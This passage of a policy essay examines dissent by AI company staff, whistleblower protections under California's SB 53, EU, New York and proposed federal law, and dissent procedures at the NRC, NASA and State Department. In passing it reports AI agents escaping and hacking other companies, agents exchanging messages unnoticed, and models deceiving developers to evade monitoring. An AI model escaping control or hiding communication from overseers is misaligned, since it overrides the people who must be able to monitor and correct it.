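| Speaking while employed | Promotion or the job itself, at some later date | A person with current knowledge is worried enough to take a risk | The freedom to go into detail |
| Signing with many others | Little, especially if managers sign too | How widely staff share a view | A precise demand that fits the critic's own case |
| Resigning with reasons | Salary, unvested shares, perhaps a career | The person would rather leave than continue | Access to information and a say in decisions |

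Coxon resigned before any of his Anthropic shares had vested and did not join a competitor, which makes his resignation a clearer sign of sincere concern than Leike's. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, which benefits when people think OpenAI is careless. But someone who cares about safety would also sensibly move to the company that seems more careful, so Leike's move does not make his criticism false.

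Sceptics noticed that Robinson had been at OpenAI long enough to have earned shares. 爱范儿 quoted an online commenter who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. The request is fair, but the answers would be hard to interpret. A critic who still holds shares could lose money by speaking out, unlike one who has sold everything. That makes their criticism more believable, but they might also leave out the worst of it to protect the share price.

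Staff who criticize their company without resigning face consequences later, if at all. Hubinger's statement that AI might kill everyone probably did him little harm at Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the company that worries most about this risk. It was riskier to say, shortly before a stock market listing, that the company had no plan. Anthropic does not appear to have punished him, and doing so would almost certainly have been embarrassing once Amodei had agreed with Coxon.

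Staff risk almost nothing by signing a statement that their chief executive has also signed. Still, a long list of names shows each signatory how many others share the concern, which a single resignation can't do. Schulman gave this as his reason for signing and called it "common knowledge". The number of names also needs to be interpreted with some caution, because almost all of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter backing Altman when their jobs and a share sale were at risk.

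People who resign also lose influence over the company, and the public may be worse off as a result. Robinson used to oversee what OpenAI told the public about the risks of its new models, and now somebody else does. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on long-term risks had left. The departures included Schulman and several members of Leike's former team, according to Fortune (2024). This fits Hirschman's warning that the best critics are often the first to leave. People who had little influence give up less by leaving, though. Leike had been losing arguments with OpenAI's leaders for some time before he left.

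These forms of dissent can also strengthen each other. Coxon had little standing to describe the views of Anthropic's senior staff, but his resignation and his comments gave Hubinger and Marks a reason to post about those views that evening. Their replies gave his account the authority it had lacked.

### What changed afterwards

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, about 28 times as many as Leike's. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril", got about one million views. Leike was far more senior, and their messages were similar, so their content cannot explain much of the difference.

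paddo credits the replies from colleagues. Lichtenberg points to the public mood, which had turned against the industry for other reasons. Polls in February and March 2026 found majority opposition to data centres for the first time, and by September 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think it good to build them rapidly. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views tells nobody whether Coxon is right.

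Some of the attention to Coxon's posts was planned. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before the posts appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared them within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Anyone with a message to spread might arrange this, and it doesn't show whether Anthropic's researchers told the truth.

Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development when Coxon resigned.

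The order of events is the best available guide to whether staff also influenced the companies.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped and hacked other companies |
| 28 July | Staff publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| By 18 August | OpenAI gives details of a two-week pause in training |
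| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a much more powerful model |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay calling for a slowdown |
| 15 September | Amodei repeats the call at a conference |
| 3 October | Robinson's essay appears |

Coxon can't have caused the August pause. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, linked it to the Hugging Face hack. The July letter might have contributed, since Nolan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused training partly in response to the growing concern, which included the letter. But before resuming training, any company would want to know how its agents had escaped, even without a letter from its staff. OpenAI also started training its next model within a month of the letter, so any effect was brief.

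Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI cancelled a model because of safety problems it found in testing, and stopped training its most advanced systems. Because of this timing, the decisions are better evidence that the company responds to incidents and test results than that it responds to resignations.

Coxon may have influenced when Amodei published his essay calling for a global slowdown and how strongly he put it, but the position predated Coxon's resignation. He published it four days after Coxon resigned, and the New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), mentioned the two events together. Anthropic had already asked for a pause mechanism in June, and Amodei had signed the staff letter in July. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also warned, days before Coxon did, that AI was entering a frightening phase.

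Amodei also promised to admit independent evaluators (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). This was more concrete than a call for a slowdown, but weeks later Anthropic and the evaluators were still arguing about who controlled what the evaluators could publish. Nvidia's chief executive told the same conference, "Run as fast as you can." Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need.

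Public criticism has had its clearest effects on contracts. OpenAI dropped its threats to departing staff within days of the Vox articles in 2024, and Google DeepMind changed its terms for new hires while Sofia Liguori's resignation was still in the news. In both cases the critics could point to an exact clause, few people would defend it, and the company could remove it at little expense. None of this is true of a request to stop training a model that may earn billions.

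### Three reasons for doubt

According to Axios, some critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of using warnings to exaggerate their products' power, in order to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But it fits executives' statements much better than it fits Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares and asked colleagues to reconsider their jobs. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan also doesn't look like advertising. Still, even a sincere warning can help sales by making the product sound powerful.

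People who think the warnings are sincere can be more hostile than those who call them hype. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist and writer Newport found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than the resignation.

Another objection is that the public hears mostly from the unhappiest staff. Contented researchers do not write resignation essays, so a reader who follows only the departures will overestimate how worried the rest are. Marks's remark that senior people worry more is a partial reply, but it is one employee's impression. The July letter is better evidence because more than 1,300 people signed it, though they endorsed preparing for a slowdown, a much milder position than Coxon's. Staff who stay have a bias in the other direction, because their salaries and shares give them a reason to feel reassured. An independent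 organisation could run an anonymous survey asking all staff at each company whether they think its safety work is adequate. The public would learn more from this than from either the resignations or the silence of those who stay.

The hardest objection to answer is that many of the claims are too general to check. Even Axios, which urged readers to take the insiders seriously, called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Estimates of the risk also vary too widely to all be reliable, even if everyone who gives one is honest. The Next Web pointed out that Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate about an unprecedented event and that many serious researchers give far lower figures. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and was later chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, put the risk of extinction from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

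Forlini (2026) complained, somewhat unfairly, that Coxon did not tell people what to do about the danger. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, but he did not explain how it would work or who would enforce it.

Some staff have given more specific reasons for resigning. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* reported that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 and accused the company, in a New York Times essay, of repeating Facebook's mistakes. She objected to its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which anyone could check. Leike's complaint about computing power was also specific, and OpenAI had the figures to confirm or refute it.

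Confidentiality is part of why other critics stay vague. A former employee can call a company reckless but is usually not allowed to describe the meeting that convinced them. Companies that find the accusations unfair could release the facts that would disprove them, or let a former employee show the evidence to an outside evaluator. Until they do, they are in a weak position to complain that critics give no details.

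## Retaliation and the laws against it

Critics who give details can lose their jobs, and the law protects only some of them. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has protected certain AI safety staff since January 2026, and EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. Both laws protect people who report to officials much better than people who speak to the press. An employee covered by either law must still show a link between her dismissal and her report, and companies rarely admit one.

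### Two disputed dismissals

A manager who wants to punish a critic can usually give no reason or give a different one. The different reason may even be true, as when the employee broke a rule that the company doesn't enforce against anyone else. The company also holds the emails and personnel files that could show whether the punishment was retaliation. Timnit Gebru and Google disagreed even about whether Google had dismissed her.

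Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team. After a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system in 2023, he wrote a memo to the board arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop spies from China and elsewhere. He says the memo caused tension between the board and management, and that HR gave him a warning. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information.

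That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He also said OpenAI had told him explicitly that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that the memo had anything to do with it.

Aschenbrenner admits he gave an internal document to outsiders, which many companies would treat as a serious breach. But if he is right about what OpenAI told him, the memo also counted against him. It would help to know whether OpenAI had fired other people for seeking outside feedback on a draft. In October 2026 it dismissed three more safety researchers over sensitive information, but that doesn't answer the question, because nobody outside the company knows how it treats staff who share documents and have no history of complaints.

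OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026. She had objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which Sam Altman had announced the previous October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Gizmodo summarised the company's stated reason in its headline, *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". TechSpot reported that the firing was not due to any issues she might have raised.

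This case is even harder to judge from outside. A company has to act on a credible discrimination complaint, even one against an internal critic, but such a complaint would also be a convenient pretext for firing that critic. The dismissal came a few months after the announcement of adult mode, which fits either explanation. An independent investigator could find out whether the complaint came before her objections, who decided to fire her, and how OpenAI handled similar complaints.

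### Evidence from other industries

The best-known figures on retaliation come from "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?", a 2010 paper by the finance scholars Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and traced who exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, more than auditors or the SEC did. Among the employees whose names were public, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

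An employee who reports a problem does not necessarily have an 82% chance of suffering for it. The researchers found their cases mainly through shareholder lawsuits, so they would have missed any fraud that a manager quietly stopped after an internal report. They also could not count anonymous employees, who are harder to punish. The figure comes from the accounts of at most a few dozen employees about their own cases. Some of them might have lost their jobs anyway, since companies caught in a fraud often cut staff.

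A better study would follow everyone who files an internal report for the next few years and compare their pay, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues. Only the companies have the data, and no AI company has published such a comparison.

The same study is also relevant to the design of whistleblower laws. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The researchers found no sign that these rewards produced more frivolous suits. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many employees who know of fraud keep quiet because they would lose too much by speaking up.

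### Which companies SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which it defines as those that have trained, or started to train, at least one model using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer. Some other duties, including publishing a safety framework and running an anonymous reporting channel, apply only to large developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

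On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. An Anthropic employee then confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so the company seems to have counted operations much as the statute does. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

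This does not exempt Anthropic from the law. One qualifying model is enough for the law to apply, even if every later model is smaller. And if the statement covers only "most" models, some could still exceed the threshold.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk in terms of "foundation models", a broad category of general-purpose models with no minimum computing power, so a safety researcher at Anthropic can report a catastrophic danger from a smaller Claude model. But the duty to publish and follow a safety framework concerns frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic skipped a promised test on a smaller model, the researcher might not be able to report that as a violation of SB 53, and would have to show that the model was dangerous.

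SB 53 exempts any company that stays below its training-compute threshold, however capable the company's models are. As training becomes more efficient, a new developer could match Anthropic's models while staying below the threshold, and its safety staff would not have the law's protection. The law partly provides for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, though the legislature would have to change them.

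### What a California employee can report

SB 53 gives its special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include deaths caused by a model that has escaped control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Ines, who tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, almost certainly qualifies, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably would not have.

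To be protected by SB 53, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her company has violated the law, for example by ignoring its own safety framework or publishing a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. She is also protected if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities put the public in "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. This second ground matters most for dissent, because she does not have to show that anyone broke a rule.

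However, Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* shows how high the bar for a catastrophic risk is. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the company's model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve at least one of these:

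- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, in either case without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Beiermeister's objection to adult content would fall far outside this definition. Ines would also have trouble meeting it. If she fears that criminals will direct the model's attacks, a company lawyer could reply that the attacks would have human oversight. If she fears that the model will attack on its own, her concern fits the definition, but she still has to explain what makes the danger "specific" when the company stopped the tests after nine days. Saying that nobody knows what the model can do would probably not be enough, but she might point to what it had learned to do by the ninth day and how fast it was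 improving.

A covered employee can take her information to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. The three researchers OpenAI fired in October had worked with outside evaluators.

SB 53's own protection also does not cover employees who report to California's Office of Emergency Services. This could mislead people, because under the same law the office collects reports of critical safety incidents, including from members of the public. An older law might still protect an employee who used the office's form.

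Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects all employees in the state when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague who can investigate. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that this includes violations of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team is therefore protected when reporting that the company broke its own framework. Section 1102.5 does not protect reports of a danger that breaks no rule.

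For today's law to protect his memo, Aschenbrenner would first have to show that assessing or managing critical incidents was part of his job. Weak security could qualify as a danger if he tied it to a catastrophe, such as thieves using a stolen model to build a weapon. It is less clear that a director counts as "a person with authority" over a researcher, because directors act as a board and do not give staff orders. SB 53 would not have protected him for sending a document to three outside researchers.

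### The reporting channel and the remedies

Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, a lower standard than reasonable cause. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

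This improves on policies that don't require any safety concern to reach the board, but a quarter is a long time in a dispute about a launch. If Ines reports on the ninth day of testing, the directors might not read her complaint until two months after the release.

The company must also tell covered employees about their rights, by posting a notice at work or writing to them each year. It cannot use a contract to stop them from making a protected report, so a broad confidentiality agreement would not prevent Ines from telling the attorney general how long the tests lasted.

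If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. The way the burden of proof is divided helps her with the problem that Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister faced. She first has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in what the company did to her, though it need not be the only or main one. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons if she had never reported anything.

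Suppose Ines reports the tests, then emails an internal document to a friend at a university, and the company fires her for the email. If a manager had complained about her report in writing, a court could well find that the report contributed to the firing. To win, the company would need strong evidence that it fires people for such emails, so its treatment of other staff would matter a great deal. If it had fired five others for the same thing, it would probably win.

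An employee who sues over retaliation can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could block or suspend the retaliation while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter her colleagues from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An injunction could matter more than damages to someone who wants to keep working on safety. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her lawyers' fees. Unlike people who report violations to the SEC, she gets no share of any penalty.

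Workers generally have one year to complain under the retaliation laws that California's Labor Commissioner enforces, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*.

SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, so the public will learn little about individual cases. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports. This should give the first official indication of whether staff use the law, but it does not have to cover what happened afterwards to the careers of those who reported.

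### Europe

Since 2021, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of many EU laws, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. Kodama and Chen say the extension applies from August 2026 to employees whose contracts are under EU law. That date appears to stand, although an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed parts of the act. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), the postponed parts are the duties for high-risk AI systems, which will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. These are separate from Article 87 and from the rules for general-purpose models. However, employees can't report a company for breaching the postponed duties until those duties apply.

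The EU's safety rules for general-purpose models start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Many of the Claude models below California's threshold could therefore still fall under these rules.

The directive covers far more people than SB 53. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and board members, including non-executives. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true and concerns a breach of EU law. A breach can include conduct that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose, which could help someone who reports that their company runs a required test too briefly to find anything. If the company harms a person who has reported, it has to prove that it had a proper reason.

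The directive protects some statements to the press. A worker can go public if she has already reported to the authorities and they have not acted in time, usually within three months. She can also go public immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. In both cases the disclosure must concern a breach of EU law, so the directive does not protect disclosures about every alarming launch.

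OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and other signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have also agreed not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks from their models. These risks include loss of control and help with cyberattacks, and people can report them without identifying a broken law. Meta did not sign. A promise to regulators is weaker protection than a right to sue, and a fired employee may have to depend on the European Commission to take up her case.

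None of this gives much protection to a researcher in San Francisco with an American contract, or to most of Google DeepMind's staff in London, who depend on British law.

### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Kodama and Chen, it resembles SB 53 but requires companies to write more detailed safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-model law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

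The most useful protection for AI staff in New York is Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, an older law that isn't specific to AI. Its wider version, in effect since January 2022, protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe that the employer is breaking the law or that its activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They don't need to work on safety, and the danger doesn't have to threaten 50 lives. They may tell a supervisor or a public body, but they must usually make a good-faith effort to warn the employer before going to a public body. If Ines worked in New York, she would have a better chance of protection over her nine days of tests under Section 740 than under SB 53.

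No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover employees, former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. They could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court for reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. Congress had still not passed such a law when Sayidali and colleagues argued for one in 2026.

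Federal action could also weaken the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) offered guidance on implementing it. That month, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced that California planned to extend its rules.

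SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If Congress replaced state AI safety laws without adding whistleblower protections, staff in California would lose their protection for reporting dangers that break no law. Section 1102.5 would still protect reports of lawbreaking, but it would cover less because companies would have fewer state rules to break.

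### Three invented disclosures

Ines's company promises in its published framework to run a cyberattack test on every frontier model, but it now skips the test altogether. She reports this to California's attorney general.

Tomas, an engineer at the same company, works on making training run faster. He thinks the company's next launch is reckless, although it breaks no law or promise. He describes the launch to a newspaper.

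Noor is a freelance contractor who grades the model's test results. She tells a manager that the company's published safety results are false.

| Law | Ines, to the attorney general | Tomas, to a newspaper | Noor, to a manager | A company director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected as a director |
| California's section 1102.5 | Protected | Not protected | Only if a court considers her an employee | Not protected as a director |
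| New York's section 740 | Protected, usually after warning the company | Not protected | Protected | Probably not protected |
| EU directive | Protected if she goes to an EU or national authority instead | Not protected, since the launch is lawful | Protected if the false results breach EU law | Protected when reporting a breach of EU law |
| Proposed federal act | Probably protected | Not protected | Probably protected | Unclear |

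Each row assumes the person works where that law applies. Ines has the easiest case because she can point to a promise, a missing test and an official named in SB 53, and she doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous.

None of these laws protects Tomas, mainly because he went to a newspaper. In New York he would have been protected if he had taken the same worry to a public body and reasonably believed there was a specific danger. In California he would not have been protected even then, because he does not work on risk. He could tell Ines, who could report it if she came to share his belief, but she would then bear the risk of retaliation in his place.

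Noor's case shows an odd gap in California's laws. She may know more about the test results than any employee does, and she told only her manager, as companies generally want people to do. The laws would still let the company end her contract the next day, unless she could persuade a court that she was really an employee.

Directors have the least protection in the United States. SB 53 ensures that they receive employees' reports, but a director cannot sue under that law if the stockholders remove her for taking one to the attorney general. She might qualify if she also had a job at the company managing the risks the law covers, as an executive might. An independent director like Helen Toner would not qualify, and Toner's paper would not have been protected anyway because it was addressed to the public and reported no violation. The EU directive explicitly includes directors, but it would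 rarely apply to the board of a Delaware company.

### How broad the protection should be

In the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published a few months before SB 53 passed, Bommasani and colleagues suggested that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports about a wider range of conduct than lawbreaking. They also noted that covering more people, such as contractors, could make companies more accountable. The legislature extended protection beyond reports of lawbreaking only for catastrophic risks, and it did not broaden coverage to groups such as contractors.

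Luskin (2025) praised SB 53 for requiring companies to provide a secure internal channel and tell staff about their rights, but concluded that its whistleblower protections are inadequate. The limit on who counts as a covered employee is hard to defend. The team at OpenAI that noticed AI agents exchanging messages in May 2026 did not understand what it saw, and the next warning could just as easily come from someone who maintains servers. That person may be unable to tell whether a strange log entry is a sign of a threat to 50 lives, let alone whether their job legally includes risk management.

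Companies can argue that allowing more people to disclose secrets outside the company increases the risk of leaks. Managers also worry that poor performers will file reports to make themselves harder to dismiss. Clear limits help employees too, because a law that protects any "serious concern" would leave them unsure what a judge would consider serious.

Those worries may have influenced the bill, but the lobbying record does not show that they did. The California State Assembly listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among its opponents. Three more groups opposed it unless it was amended. These positions covered the whole bill, most of which concerned frameworks and incident reports, and some of the organizations had not yet responded to the latest changes.

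Reports to the attorney general carry little risk of leaks, because the office already handles trade secrets and SB 53 keeps these reports out of public records. Protecting all employees and contractors who report to the office would therefore add few new risks. A company could still dismiss a bad employee for good reasons, provided that it had documented them. The health care figures suggest that even paying whistleblowers need not bring many baseless claims, although judging whether an AI model is dangerous is much harder than spotting a false invoice.

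Whether to protect disclosures to the press is a harder question. Newspapers can't be trusted as much as officials with a way around a model's safeguards, and once they print a secret, it can't be taken back. But if officials do nothing about a serious warning, a law that covers only reports to officials leaves the employee with no other protected option. The EU lets people go public after the authorities have failed to act, or when danger is imminent, which is a sensible compromise. California could adopt this approach for catastrophic risks and still exclude details that would help an attacker. Three months is far too long to wait when a launch is days away, so employees would mostly have to rely on the exception for imminent danger.

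## Formal dissent procedures and how an AI company could use them

A formal dissent procedure gives staff who object to a decision a written answer from someone competent while managers can still change it, even if nobody has broken a rule. Whistleblower laws mostly help people later, after their employer has punished them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), NASA and the State Department all have formal dissent procedures. Staff who use them cannot veto a decision, and there is little evidence on how often their objections change one. An AI company could copy most of the steps, but it would have to finish them in days and let the objector appeal to someone who can stop a launch.

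### The nuclear regulator's two procedures

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants. Its staff can use the non-concurrence process to object to a draft, and the Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) program to object to a position the agency has already adopted. In both cases they should normally talk to their managers first.

Under a directive from the NRC (2020), people who write or review a draft can refuse to approve it and explain why on a form. The manager above the person who will sign the document handles the objection, so the signer doesn't judge a complaint about their own decision. Everyone else whose approval the draft needs sees the objection, and those who have already approved it can change their minds. The document normally can't go out until the manager has finished, and nobody may blame the objector for the delay. Suppose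 Ines, whose company cut its cyberattack tests from three weeks to nine days, had the same right. If she used it, the launch would wait for an answer, and colleagues who had approved it would learn that the tests had ended twelve days early.

The DPO program is more elaborate. A later directive from the NRC (2023) sets out these steps:

1. **Submission.** The employee describes the agency's position, her own view, the consequences if the agency ignores her, and the alternatives. She can suggest experts to review the case.
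2. **Screening.** A program manager checks that the issue qualifies and may try to settle it informally.
3. **Panel.** Three experts normally review the case, including one from the employee's list. The chair usually comes from another office. Members should have no authority over the employee and, if possible, no part in the disputed position.
4. **Review.** The panel and the employee agree on a summary of the issues. The panel should disregard her motives and qualifications.
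5. **Decision.** The director of the office that produced the disputed document usually decides, and must give reasons that an independent reader could follow.
6. **Appeal.** The employee can appeal to the agency's executive director, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them.
7. **Publication.** If the employee asks, managers consider releasing the file, with or without redactions.

The panel is more independent than the office director, who makes the decision, is not bound by the panel's report, and may be rejecting a criticism of their own staff. The appeal partly makes up for this, but contractors can't appeal. An employee can stay anonymous by filing through a manager who keeps her name secret. If she loses, she still has to do the work the decision requires.

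For years the main complaint was that the procedures were slow. The NRC aimed to decide a DPO within 135 business days, about six months, but sometimes took longer. Non-concurrences took 59 business days. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group, urged the agency to speed up and match its effort to each issue's safety significance (Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025)). In March 2026 the NRC set new targets of 11 to 15 business days for a non-concurrence and 11 to 21 for a DPO, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The agency now ranks objections by their importance for safety, checks whether it has already answered the same point, and frees reviewers from their other work.

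Two non-concurrences handled under the new system took an average of 7.5 business days. The agency's executive director said the reviews would be just as thorough as before, but two cases are far too few to confirm that.

### What happened to the people who used them

Few people use these procedures. The NRC (2014) reported that it had received 28 DPOs between 2004 and late 2014 and had decided 24 of them. Staff now use the two procedures in at most about ten cases a year, out of thousands of decisions. This may be because they settle most disagreements in conversation, or because some are afraid to file.

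Some objectors have persuaded their panels. An NRC employee argued that the agency had wrongly cited the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska for violations after a 2017 inspection. The panel agreed that the citations lacked justification, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*. This dissenter thought the regulator had been too strict, so a dissent procedure does not always lead to more caution.

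In another case, the NRC let a plant keep running with a broken emergency generator. A panel found that the staff had not adequately recorded why 21 days without the generator was acceptable, or how they had judged the chance that the remaining generator would fail from the same cause. The Union of Concerned Scientists' account is titled *NRC's Decision Making: 18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong*, which implies that the approval stood anyway. If so, the objectors were heard carefully but did not change the decision.

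The NRC does not appear to publish how often objections change a decision. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures. The agency's tracking data confirmed complaints that the procedures were slow but couldn't confirm or refute the other concerns, such as doubts about objectivity. Harrison's interviewees largely agreed that the NRC would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal way to be heard. That is a respectable reason for an employer to keep them, but an AI company couldn't cite a procedure like that as evidence that its launches are safe.

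Fear of reprisal has declined at the NRC but persists. An internal study released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) found that the share of staff who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015. In 2015, about 62% were willing to use the formal dissent procedures and about 15% were not. Most of those unwilling feared the consequences. In 2010 the agency's inspector general confirmed that several people had received lower performance ratings right after filing a non-concurrence, but could not show that the filing was the cause.

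The study's survey of people who had filed DPOs is too small to be conclusive. The NRC blacked out the results, but a critic obtained them. Everyone who answered in 2016 reported a negative consequence, though Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, conceded that there may have been only one respondent that year. Congress later required the NRC to report on what it had done about the study's recommendations.

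### NASA and the Columbia accident

Foam insulation hit the space shuttle Columbia's left wing during its launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, counted three requests, none of which led to pictures. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it because he did not want to bypass his superiors. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

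The board found that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but this time they had to show that it was unsafe, and they needed the pictures to do so. Ines has the same problem with her missing tests.

The board recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs. It would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA now separates the managers who run a project from the people who hold technical authority over its engineering, safety and crew health. A project manager who wants to skip a required test can't approve the exception alone.

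NASA's rules for space flight projects also let staff agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. It goes to the next level of management and can go as high as NASA's administrator. The joint document is a good idea because managers don't have to work out which facts are in dispute.

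NASA's best-known test of this system came in 2006. The agency's chief engineer and chief safety officer opposed launching the shuttle Discovery that July because foam might come loose again. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right, because even a fairly dangerous flight usually succeeds. But unlike in the Columbia case, everyone knew who had objected and why.

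NASA's overall record is harder to judge. A 2013 comparison of agencies, which Harrison used, found that NASA measured how well its procedure worked only through questions in staff surveys.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Under its Foreign Affairs Manual, employees who are US citizens can write to the department's leaders about substantive questions of foreign policy. The Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary of state, passes the message to senior officials. The manual has long required the staff to acknowledge a message within two working days and normally to reply in substance within 30 to 60 working days. No expert panel reviews the message, and the writer has no right of appeal.

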